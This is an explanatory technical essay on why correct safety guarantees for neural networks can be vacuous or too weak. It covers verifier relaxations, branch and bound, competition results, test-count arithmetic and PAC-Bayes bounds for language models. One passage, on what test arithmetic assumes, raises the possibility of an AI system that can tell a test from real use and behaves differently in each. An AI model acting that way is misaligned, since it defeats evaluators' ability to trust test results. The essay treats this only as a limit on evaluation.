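# When sound safety guarantees become vacuous, and what practitioners do about it

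## What a sound guarantee is and when it says nothing

A safety guarantee is a claim about how a system will behave, supported by a proof or a statistical argument. Regulators demand strong evidence of this kind for aircraft and nuclear plants, and researchers are trying to produce it for neural networks, which learn their behaviour from training data and which nobody can check by reading the code. A guarantee can be correct and still be useless. For example, every classifier gets at most 100% of its answers wrong, so proving this about a particular classifier does not show that it works.

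Four lines of research often run into this problem. Certified robustness research seeks proofs that small changes to an input, such as slight shifts in pixel brightness, cannot change a classifier's output. Generalization theory bounds the errors a trained model will make on new data. Reachability analysis works out where a moving system, such as a drone, could end up. Guaranteed safe AI, the newest of the four, seeks quantitative guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out this programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

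### The vocabulary

A method is *sound* if it never certifies a false claim when its assumptions hold. A bridge inspector who passes only bridges that can carry their load is sound, even if the inspector rejects some good ones. An inspector who rejects every bridge is also sound, so soundness alone is easy to achieve.

In computing, the inspector is a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that a system meets a *specification*, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists three possible verdicts: the property holds, the system violates it, or the answer is unknown. A *complete* verifier, given enough time, always returns a proof or a counterexample. Trying every input is sound and complete but infeasible for images, since a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10^1888 different values. The 2019 definition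 of soundness requires only that the property really holds whenever the verifier reports that it does, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires every counterexample to be genuine. The narrower definition is the one that matters for a safety claim, because a false certificate puts people at risk.

Fast verifiers usually work by *overapproximation*. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the procedure. The verifier computes a region that contains every output the network can produce for the permitted inputs, and usually some it cannot. It then checks the worst point in that region. If that point meets the specification, all the real outputs must meet it too.

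The surplus can prevent a verifier from proving a property that holds. For example, a toy network might copy its input x twice and subtract one copy from the other, so that its output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only ranges records that each copy lies between 0 and 1, but not that the copies are equal, so it computes an output range of −1 to 1. That range is correct but *loose*, meaning far from the real quantity; a range from −0.01 to 0.01 would be *tight*. If the specification requires an output below 0.5, the verifier cannot prove that the network meets it, although the network always does. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of networks, calls this outcome a "don't know" state.

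A guarantee is *vacuous* when it is true but no more informative than the trivial value, which was known before any analysis. A guarantee that isn't vacuous may still not be *useful*, which requires it to be tight enough to settle the decision at hand. A proof that a spam filter errs on at most 5% of messages may be all its owner needs. The same 5% bound for a brake controller is also far from vacuous, but it is too weak to justify releasing the car.

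### What is known without any analysis

The trivial value depends on what the analysis is trying to limit.

| Field | Quantity under analysis | Trivial value |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization bounds | Error rate on new data | 100%, or 90% as the chance level for ten balanced classes |
| Certified robustness | Range of outputs under the allowed changes | A range in which any class could win |
| Reachability analysis | States the system can enter | A set that overlaps the unsafe region |
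| Guaranteed safe AI | Probability of harm | 1 |

A computed reachable set that overlaps the unsafe region doesn't settle whether the system is safe, so it is vacuous as a safety guarantee. It may still rule out many other states the system might have reached.

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) works through an example of a small network that sorts images into two classes. The network has 100 hidden units, every weight is either +1 or −1, and it classifies all 10,000 training images correctly. There are 2^1,000,100 networks of this shape, and the bound, which is from the PAC-Bayes family of generalization bounds, grows with the logarithm of that number. With 95% probability, the average error is at most √(ln(2^1,000,100 / 0.05) / 20,000). The tutorial gives this value as 13.58, but the formula gives about 5.9. Neither value is informative, because an error rate can never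 exceed 1, or 100%.

The tutorial still calls the bound vacuous with a million training images, but the formula gives about 0.59, or 59%. This is below 100%, so the bound is not vacuous by the strict standard, but random guessing between two balanced classes would have an error rate of only 50%. Anyone who reports a "non-vacuous" bound therefore needs to state which of these trivial values it beats. Even a bound that beats both can be loose. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) reports error limits between 16% and 22% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the actual error was around 3%.

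### Three different defects

Disappointing guarantees can have different defects that need different fixes, and calling them all vacuous obscures this. The 590% bound is vacuous in the proper sense because it excludes nothing. A 5% bound on a brake controller excludes a great deal but is too weak for the decision. A proof can also succeed because its specification requires nothing, as when a verifier confirms that a classifier's answer stays the same when its input does not change.

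Better mathematics may make a vacuous bound informative. It may not help a weak bound that is already as tight as the evidence permits, if the decision requires more evidence or a different kind. Tightening cannot fix an empty specification, because the proof is already exact. A team that confuses these problems can spend a year tightening a proof when it needs more test data.

### The held-out bound

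Ordinary testing provides the clearest case of a bound that is informative, tight and too weak. Suppose testers take a finished system, run n trials on data that played no part in building it, and see no failures. Let p be the true probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. Now choose a tolerated risk of error, δ, say 5%, and find the value of p at which a clean run has exactly that chance:

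(1 − p)^n = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If n trials produce no failures, the testers can state with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ = 0.05. If the rate were higher, they would see no failures in n trials less than 5% of the time. The 95% confidence means that someone who follows this procedure will state a false limit in at most 5% of test runs, not that this particular system has a 95% probability of being safe.

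Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives the result as a special case of a bound that allows for any number of observed errors. Because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), the limit is never larger than ln(1/δ)/n, and for small limits the two are nearly equal. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, which gives the "rule of three" familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember that after n operations without a given complication, its maximum risk is about 3/n.

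With 3,000 clean trials, the limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A single failure among the 3,000 raises it to about 0.16%. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a procedure for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, lists the exact minimum numbers of clean trials: 29 for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes about ten times as many trials, so a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million.

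This bound falls below the trivial value after a single clean trial, which lowers it to 95%. A second lowers it to 78%. Langford calls the bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because, for all but very low error rates, it fails about as often as δ allows. Without extra assumptions, better statistics will get little more out of the same trials. Langford also describes an unsound alternative. Many researchers report the average error plus or minus two standard deviations. After a test with no errors, this method gives an interval of zero width around zero, as if a finite test had proved the classifier perfect.

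In safety-critical software, an informative bound can fall far short of the required reliability. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems that are allowed a failure probability of only 10^-7 to 10^-9 in a mission of one to ten hours. At 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission, the average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that testers can run fast. If a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take about 1.3 years.

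Computers have improved since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that emulators now make very long tests feasible. But the requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in 10^7 demands, and the proposed British EPR reactor's no more than once in 10^9. Demonstrating the EPR figure with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion trials without a failure.

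The same arithmetic applies to tests of language models, at a smaller scale. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies it to AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 prompts. A clean result puts the harm rate below about 0.6%, which is reasonable evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. A model that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and a model with half that harm rate would pass about 77% of the time, so a pass barely helps to tell them apart. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but fall short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones.

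### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All of these numbers rest on the assumption that the trials are drawn independently from the distribution the system will meet in use, which Langford calls the "only unverifiable assumption" of the theory. The testers must also settle on the system before they see the test data. If a developer repairs a fault after trial 2,500, the repaired program is a new system and the count starts again from zero.

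Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. If each mile is treated as an independent trial, the held-out bound supports that claim with only about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the limit is three failures per million miles. Both figures hold only while traffic conditions stay the same as in the test, and human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

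Reweighting can repair some of the mismatch. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) sorts test cases into classes and weights the results by how often each class should occur in operation. This helps with classes the testers sampled too rarely, provided the model of operating conditions is right, but it cannot supply results for situations nobody included. A system that can tell a test from real use is a harder case, because it may behave differently in the two however many trials the testers run. Kaur raises this possibility for AI models, as do Dalrymple and colleagues. Littlewood and Strigini add a more mundane doubt about whether the software that runs the tests and marks the answers is trustworthy. They argue that as cheaper computing removes the statistical limit on what anyone can claim, doubts of this sort become the limit instead.

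### What a verdict means for safety

A failed proof does not show that a system is unsafe. In the subtraction example, the network was fine, but the verifier's range was too wide. A proof can also fail because the computed reachable set overlaps an unsafe region that the real system never enters. Treating every such failure as a violation means rejecting safe systems, possibly in favour of older ones that have not been proven safe either.

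A successful proof can also mislead, because it covers only the specification as written and the mathematical object that the verifier analysed. In guaranteed safe AI, the guarantee holds relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its environment, and real events may not match that description. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that even a proof about a network computed at full numerical precision may not hold for the version in use. It is hard to establish how often such mismatches occur. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

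The unknown verdict is the easiest to misuse, because an organization under pressure to release a product can treat the absence of a counterexample as a pass. To prevent this, Srivastava's procedure, which nobody has yet tested empirically, requires evaluators to set the highest tolerable failure rate before testing. If the test's upper limit on the failure rate is higher than that, the claim remains "Unresolved" rather than "safe", and an unresolved claim blocks full deployment where the possible harm is severe or irreversible. With a tolerance of one in a thousand, 299 clean trials give evaluators some information about the system but not enough to approve it.

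### Five responses

Practitioners faced with a vacuous or weak guarantee have five main options. They can tighten the bound with better mathematics or more computation. They can change the system, for example by training a network to be easier to verify. They can accept a guarantee that holds with high probability when certainty is out of reach. They can openly give up soundness and report an estimate, labelled as such. Or they can prove properties of a model of the world, but they must then show that the model covers everything that matters for safety.

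## Tightening the proof in certified robustness

People who build verifiers respond to an "unknown" verdict by tightening the analysis. If the network is robust, a tighter analysis may prove it without anyone having to retrain the network, weaken the claim or give up soundness.

Some unknown verdicts clearly come from the analysis alone. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a tool called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The two networks are equally robust, so if a proof succeeds on the original and fails on the rewritten one, the failure must come from the proof method.

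### The quantity to bound

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, set out the standard problem. An attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most a small amount ε. The network gives every class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class. For each wrong class, the verifier wants the worst-case margin:

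m* = the maximum, over all allowed images, of (score of the wrong class − score of the right class).

If m* is negative for every wrong class, no allowed change alters the answer. Computing m* exactly is intractable in general, so the verifier computes an upper bound m instead. If m is also negative for every wrong class, robustness is proven, but a positive m leaves the question open. Each proof covers one image and its near neighbours. A network's *certified accuracy* is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust.

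Most networks in this field use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign for every allowed image behaves like a linear function. The proof's looseness comes from *unstable* neurons, whose input can take either sign.

### One small network, three methods

Take a network with a single input x between −1 and 1 and the output

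y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first neuron is active when x is positive and the second when x is negative, so y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. If the specification requires y to be at most 1.5, the network meets it.

*Interval propagation* tracks only the range of each neuron, like the verifier in the earlier subtraction example. Both neurons have inputs between −1 and 1, so their outputs lie between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the verdict is unknown. But y can't actually reach 2, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval propagation is very fast, but it misses this because it doesn't track that the two neurons share an input.

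The *triangle relaxation* keeps that record. Between −1 and 1 the graph of ReLU is a bent line, and the smallest convex shape around it is a triangle. The top edge runs straight from the point (−1, 0) to the point (1, 1), which gives

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1)/2.

When the verifier adds these two limits, x cancels out and y is at most 1. The property is proved.

*Splitting* divides the inputs at x = 0 and treats each half as a separate problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs x, so intervals are enough to give a limit of 1. By symmetry, the other half also has a limit of 1. The larger of the two limits holds for all the inputs, so the overall limit is 1, which is exact.

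| Method | Upper limit on y | Verdict on "y is at most 1.5" |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 2 | Unknown |
| Triangle relaxation | 1 | Proved |
| Splitting at x = 0 | 1 | Proved |

If the specification instead required y to be at most 0.9, it would be false, and no sound method could prove it. The triangle limit of 1 would not show whether the specification held, but running the network once at x = 1 would disprove it. Many verifiers therefore attack the network before attempting a proof. A common attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most favours a wrong answer.

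### Linear bounds

A verifier can draw a triangle around every unstable neuron and use a linear-programming solver to find the largest output consistent with all the triangles, but this is slow for large networks. CROWN, a method from 2018, instead uses one straight line above each neuron and one below. It substitutes these lines backwards from the output to the input to get an upper bound on the output that is linear in the pixels. It then maximizes this bound by setting each pixel to whichever end of its range raises the total. The calculation needs no solver and runs well on graphics processors.

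The line above an unstable neuron is fixed, but the verifier can choose the one below. For a neuron with input a, any line αa with α between 0 and 1 stays under the ReLU graph. The choice can matter a great deal, as a second small network shows:

h = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5).

As x goes from −1 to 1, h stays at 0 until x = 0, climbs to a peak of 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0. To limit h from above, the verifier needs the upper line for the first neuron and, because of the minus sign, a lower line for the second:

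h ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5).

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its maximum is at one end of the range. It equals 3α at x = −1 and 1 − α at x = 1. The limit is 3 when α = 1 and 1 when α = 0. The best choice, α = 1/4, gives 0.75. A refinement called alpha-CROWN searches for good slopes across the whole network at once. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so the search can stop at any time and the limit will still be sound.

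In this example, neither better slopes nor the full triangle relaxation can bring the upper bound on h below 0.75. The true maximum is 0.5, so a specification requiring h to be at most 0.6 would hold, but the verdict would remain unknown. Any method that relaxes neurons one at a time can leave a gap like this.

### Semidefinite bounds and the certificates of 2018

Analysing neurons jointly can narrow the gap. Raghunathan and colleagues start from an exact description of a ReLU neuron with input a and output z: z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, and z(z − a) = 0. The last condition forces z to be either 0 or a, and the first two make it the larger. These conditions are hard to work with because they multiply unknowns together. The *semidefinite relaxation* replaces each product with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. If the variables equalled the true products, the matrix would have rank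 one, but that condition is hard to impose. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, a weaker condition that makes the problem convex. Every real behaviour of the network still satisfies the relaxed conditions, so the resulting limit is sound. The matrix also has entries for pairs of neurons, which preserve some information about how the neurons vary together.

One example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −ε and ε, and two neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The true maximum of the neurons' sum is 2ε. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 4ε, the triangle relaxation gives 3ε, and the semidefinite relaxation gives (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. The triangle relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite one for a single neuron, but the semidefinite relaxation has the advantage when there are several. For networks with random weights, that gap grows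 with the square root of the dimension.

In 2018, certificates worked well only on networks trained to suit a particular relaxation. On other networks, the earlier relaxations could guarantee only that the error rate was below some bound higher than 90%. Such a guarantee is vacuous for MNIST, because guessing at random among its ten digits gives an error rate of about 90%.

One such case was a network trained to withstand projected gradient descent. Such networks held up against known attacks, but earlier work had certified them only for small input changes, such as ε = 0.05. The semidefinite relaxation gave the first non-trivial certificate for a moderately sized one at ε = 0.1. In concurrent work, Tjeng and Tedrake obtained one at the same ε using exact search. The improvement came entirely from the analysis, as the verifiers would predict. More surprisingly, on networks trained to suit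 other relaxations, the semidefinite relaxation gave tighter certificates than those relaxations did.

Semidefinite methods did not become the standard. None of the descriptions of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition lists a semidefinite relaxation. The leading tools combine linear bounds that are fast to compute with extensive splitting.

### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* turns splitting into a systematic search. The verifier computes a bound for the whole problem. If the bound is too loose to settle the property, the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It discards any part shown to satisfy the property and keeps splitting the rest until no parts remain, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

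In the second small network, one split at x = 0 is enough. To the left of 0, both neurons output 0. To the right, the first neuron outputs exactly x, so

h ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5),

which equals α at x = 0 and 1 − α at x = 1. With α = 1/2 the limit is 0.5, the true maximum, and the verifier can now prove that h is at most 0.6. The best slope has changed from 1/4 to 1/2, so it pays to optimise the slopes again after each split.

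Splitting the input works well when there are only a few inputs. A small colour image has 3,072, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead. One branch assumes that a neuron's input is positive and the other assumes that it is negative, and within each branch that neuron is linear. Beta-CROWN builds these assumptions into the linear bounds. On a ReLU network, this search is complete because it eventually runs out of unstable neurons to split. But it may take far too long, since 100 unstable neurons allow up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. The search is practical only when most branches close early, and tighter bounds close them earlier.

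Verifiers can tighten the proof with *cutting planes*, which are extra inequalities that hold for everything the network can do but rule out some of the impossible cases that a relaxation allows. In the first small network, the two neurons' outputs never add up to more than 1. Adding that inequality to the interval analysis lowers the limit from 2 to 1 without any splitting. Alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines optimised slopes, branch and bound, and cutting planes, some of which it infers from the search.

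Exact methods have become much faster. Before 2018, certifying a single example could take hours on a network with around 100 hidden neurons. Verifying one property of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

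### What verifiers settle now

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Alpha-beta-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In the 2026 main track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters, and the tool settled all of them. Excluding safeNLP, it settled 91%.

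The table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results on eight of the 24 benchmarks. The 2026 figures come from Ladner and colleagues, and the 2025 figures come from Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances in 2026 | Proved | Falsified | Unknown | Unknown in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
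| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 | 74.7% | 25.3% | 0% | 0% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 38.7% | 61.3% | 0% | 0% |
| VGGNet-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 69.5% | 19.0% | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 63.5% | 16.5% | 20.0% | 35.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0% | 80.0% | 20.0% | 4.4% |
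| Challenging certified training | Not listed | 60 | 45.0% | 18.3% | 36.7% | New in 2026 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 0% | 38.5% | 37.5% |

Comparisons between the years are rough because the instances change. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled every safeNLP instance in both years but proved 433 in 2025 and 418 in 2026, so the two sets cannot have been the same. The drop in unknown verdicts on CIFAR-100 is larger than chance would usually produce with 200 instances a year. Results on TinyImageNet and the vision transformers barely changed. Results on traffic signs got worse, although that benchmark is small and the organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. No tool proved any traffic-sign property in either year.

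Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the table has no unknown verdicts, while the vision transformers, about 2,000 times smaller, have the most. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties let only one pixel vary, which makes them much easier than the network's size suggests. The transformer instances are hard by design. The benchmark's creators removed every image for which a basic CROWN-like method found a proof or a strong attack, with 1,000 restarts, found a counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN left 77 of the remaining 200 open. Many of these images may well be robust, but a failed attack cannot prove it. (ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200, a result that Ladner and colleagues do not explain.)

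The results also indicate how much splitting contributes. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which attacks the network and then tries CROWN and alpha-CROWN without splitting. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for alpha-beta-CROWN, though SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may account for part of the difference. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. On a malware-detection benchmark, however, it settled 149 of 150 instances, so simple bounds are sometimes enough.

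Building a strong verifier also takes less human effort than it used to. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 instances and incurred no penalties for wrong answers. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

### When a better proof would help

An unknown verdict counts against a network's certified accuracy even if the network is robust, which can distort comparisons. Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on six image classifiers he had trained for certified robustness, testing 10,000 images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, and those alone used more than 800 hours of computing time.

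Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs and are tested against changes of up to ε = 2/255, or two brightness steps per pixel. The narrower network has a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% of images timing out, while the wider one has 60.3%, with 14.3% timing out. If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network would lead, with 74.6% to the narrower network's 72.6%. Determining which network is more robust would require a better verifier or more time.

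At ε = 8/255, by contrast, the narrower of the two CIFAR-10 networks trained for that setting has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Verification timed out on only 1.3% of images, so even a perfect verifier could not raise the figure above 36.8%. Most of the shortfall comes from images that the network misclassifies or for which a real counterexample exists, so raising certified accuracy much further requires changing the network.

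### The distance to frontier language models

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, or nearly 1,300 times as many. Developers of today's frontier models rarely publish their sizes, so this comparison uses an older model that is probably smaller than they are.

Parameter counts understate the gap between the competition's networks and language models, because language models are transformers, which are among the hardest networks in the competition to verify. The two transformers in the vision-transformer benchmark have two or three layers and three attention heads each, and their creators simplified the design to make verification feasible. GPT-3 has 96 layers and over two million times as many parameters. Some of the competition's image-generating networks also contain transformer components and are much larger,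 with up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs can vary.

Language also makes the specification harder to write, because a small change in meaning is harder to define than a small change in brightness. The safeNLP benchmark gets around this by using a separate language model to convert reworded versions of a sentence into lists of numbers, then drawing the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The test is whether a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. The proof covers only that classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, and leaves out the language model. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the benchmark's 662 counterexamples may describe inputs that no user could type.

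## Tightening the proof in generalization bounds

Generalization bounds for neural networks are often far above 100%, like the 590% bound on the small network with binary weights. That bound treats all networks of the same shape as equally likely. Other bounds in the PAC-Bayes family can be much tighter because they assign some networks a higher probability before training starts.

### The PAC-Bayes formula

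A PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") usually applies to a *randomized* classifier, which draws new weights from a probability distribution for each prediction. The distribution it uses after training is the *posterior*, Q. The bound also depends on a *prior* distribution, P, which researchers must choose without using the training data. If they choose the prior poorly, the bound still holds but is loose.

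Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard form, which McAllester proved and Maurer tightened. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ),

where both errors are averages over networks drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. It is zero if training leaves the distribution unchanged. If Q is simply the prior narrowed to one-thousandth of its probability, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 *nats* (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The more narrowly training selects among networks, the greater the risk that it has picked one that fits the training data by luck, so the penalty rises.

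For example, suppose a classifier makes no errors on MNIST's 60,000 training images, and δ is 0.05. The logarithmic term is then about 9.2, and the table shows the resulting limits on error. The last column uses a sharper version of the theorem. The square-root formula is a simplification of that version.

| KL divergence (nats) | Square-root formula | Sharper version |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | 8.0% |
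| 50,000 | 65% | 57% |
| 120,000 | 100% | 86% |
| 500,000 | 204% | 99.98% |

The square-root bound becomes vacuous when the divergence reaches about 2n, or 120,000 nats. The sharper version never reaches 100%, but a 99.98% bound on the error rate is useless when random guessing among ten digits is wrong 90% of the time.

With no training errors, the sharper bound is 1 − e^(−(KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n). Replacing KL + ln(2√n/δ) with ln(1/δ) gives 1 − δ^(1/n), the held-out bound for a test with no errors. The KL term is therefore the main reason the bound is looser when a classifier is evaluated on its training data.

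A network with a million weights can easily reach a divergence of 500,000 nats. Suppose the prior and posterior for each weight are bell curves of equal width, and training moves the centre by one standard deviation. Each weight then adds half a nat to the divergence. The divergence is larger if the network works only when its weights are close to particular values, because the posterior then has to be much narrower than the prior.

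*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) computed such bounds for six MNIST classifiers, using the widest posterior that kept accuracy loss within 3%.

| Network | Weights | Test error | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 7,850 | 7.65% | 45% |
| Two-layer network | 101,770 | 2.62% | 148% |
| LeNet-5 | 110,578 | 1.00% | 153% |
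| Wide convolutional network | 390,410 | 1.02% | 288% |
| Four-layer network | 600,970 | 2.27% | 358% |
| Deep convolutional network | 4,203,522 | 0.82% | 947% |

In the largest network, the posterior is about a twentieth as wide as the prior. That alone adds about 2.5 nats per weight to the KL divergence, or more than 10 million nats in total.

Vashishtha proposes an alternative bound that does not depend on the number of weights. Its values for these networks are between 8.8% and 16.1%, but they are not guarantees because the proof has a gap. The prior is over possible data distributions instead of weights, and the theorem requires the full divergence between prior and posterior. The calculation sorts the data into 256 cells and uses the divergence between the resulting coarser versions of the prior and posterior, which is never larger than the full divergence and may be smaller. With a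 single cell, the computed divergence would be zero, and any network with no training errors would receive a bound of about 0.9%, even if it had memorised random labels.

### Cheaper posteriors and shorter files

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds by searching for a posterior that made the bound small. They divided the MNIST digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. Their error bounds of 16% to 22% apply to a randomized network, not to the ordinary network where the search began.

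Later researchers also improved the prior by fitting it to part of the training data. The bound is still valid if the formula's training error and n are based only on the remaining examples. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2021 error bound by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues of about 2.3% on MNIST, for a randomized network with a test error of about 1.4%.

Compression offers a way to bound a single network with fixed weights. The prior gives each network a probability that depends on the length of its compressed file. In place of the KL divergence, the formula then has ln(1/P(h)), which for a file of C bits is at most

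C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

If a network compresses to one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, and makes no errors on 60,000 training images, the bound on its error rate on new images is about 22%. If it were instead stored as a million 32-bit weights, the bound would be about 1,360%. The guarantee covers the network reconstructed from the compressed file, so if compression changes the network's behaviour, the original has no guarantee.

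Göring and colleagues list two compression results for LeNet-5, a small image classifier with a test error of about 1% on MNIST. Zhou and colleagues bounded that error at about 46% in 2019, and Lotfi and colleagues lowered the bound to 11.6% in 2022. The 2022 method gave weaker bounds on harder data, about 58% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 94.6% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The CIFAR-100 bound is still below the 99% error rate of random guessing, and Göring and colleagues write that they know of no earlier non-vacuous bound on that dataset.

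### Language models

Language models raise two further difficulties. Their usual loss has no upper limit, although the formula requires one, and the words in a text are not independent. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) found ways around both problems in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*.

The loss is the number of bits needed to encode each *token*, a word or part of a word. If a model gives the actual next token probability p, its loss on that token is −log₂ p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The researchers therefore *smoothed* the model by mixing a small share α of random guessing into its predictions. With a vocabulary of V tokens, no probability can fall below α/V, so the loss never exceeds log₂(V/α). To get independent examples, they treated each document as a single data point.

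They also needed a model that fit in a very small file. Their method, SubLoRA, trains a short list of numbers, which a fixed random procedure expands into changes to all the weights. A random seed can regenerate the procedure and the starting weights, so the file stores little more than the list.

For a model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters), the resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token. This bound is not vacuous, because guessing uniformly from the vocabulary gives 15.62 bits. But the compressed model is poor. Its actual loss on validation text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally, and it often writes ungrammatical text. The normally trained model gives the correct token about 70 times as much probability on average (geometric mean), but its own bound is a vacuous 70.76 bits.

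*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) obtained bounds for much better models by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens are not independent, so the proof uses a result about *martingales*, sequences of quantities whose expected change at each step, given everything so far, is zero. Of the two datasets, OpenWebText has 9 billion tokens and Amber has 1.2 trillion. With n this large, the formula allows much longer files, so the researchers could take models that others had already trained and *quantize* them, storing each weight with fewer bits.

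The table gives bounds from both papers. Top-1 error is the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is wrong, and random guessing has an error of 99.99%.

| Model | Data points | Bound, bits per token | Random guessing | Top-1 error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M, SubLoRA | Documents | 12.12 | 15.62 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2, 124M, quantized | Tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
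| GPT-2, 355M, quantized | Tokens | 8.50 | 15.62 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, 774M, quantized | Tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2-bit | Tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B, 2-bit | Tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
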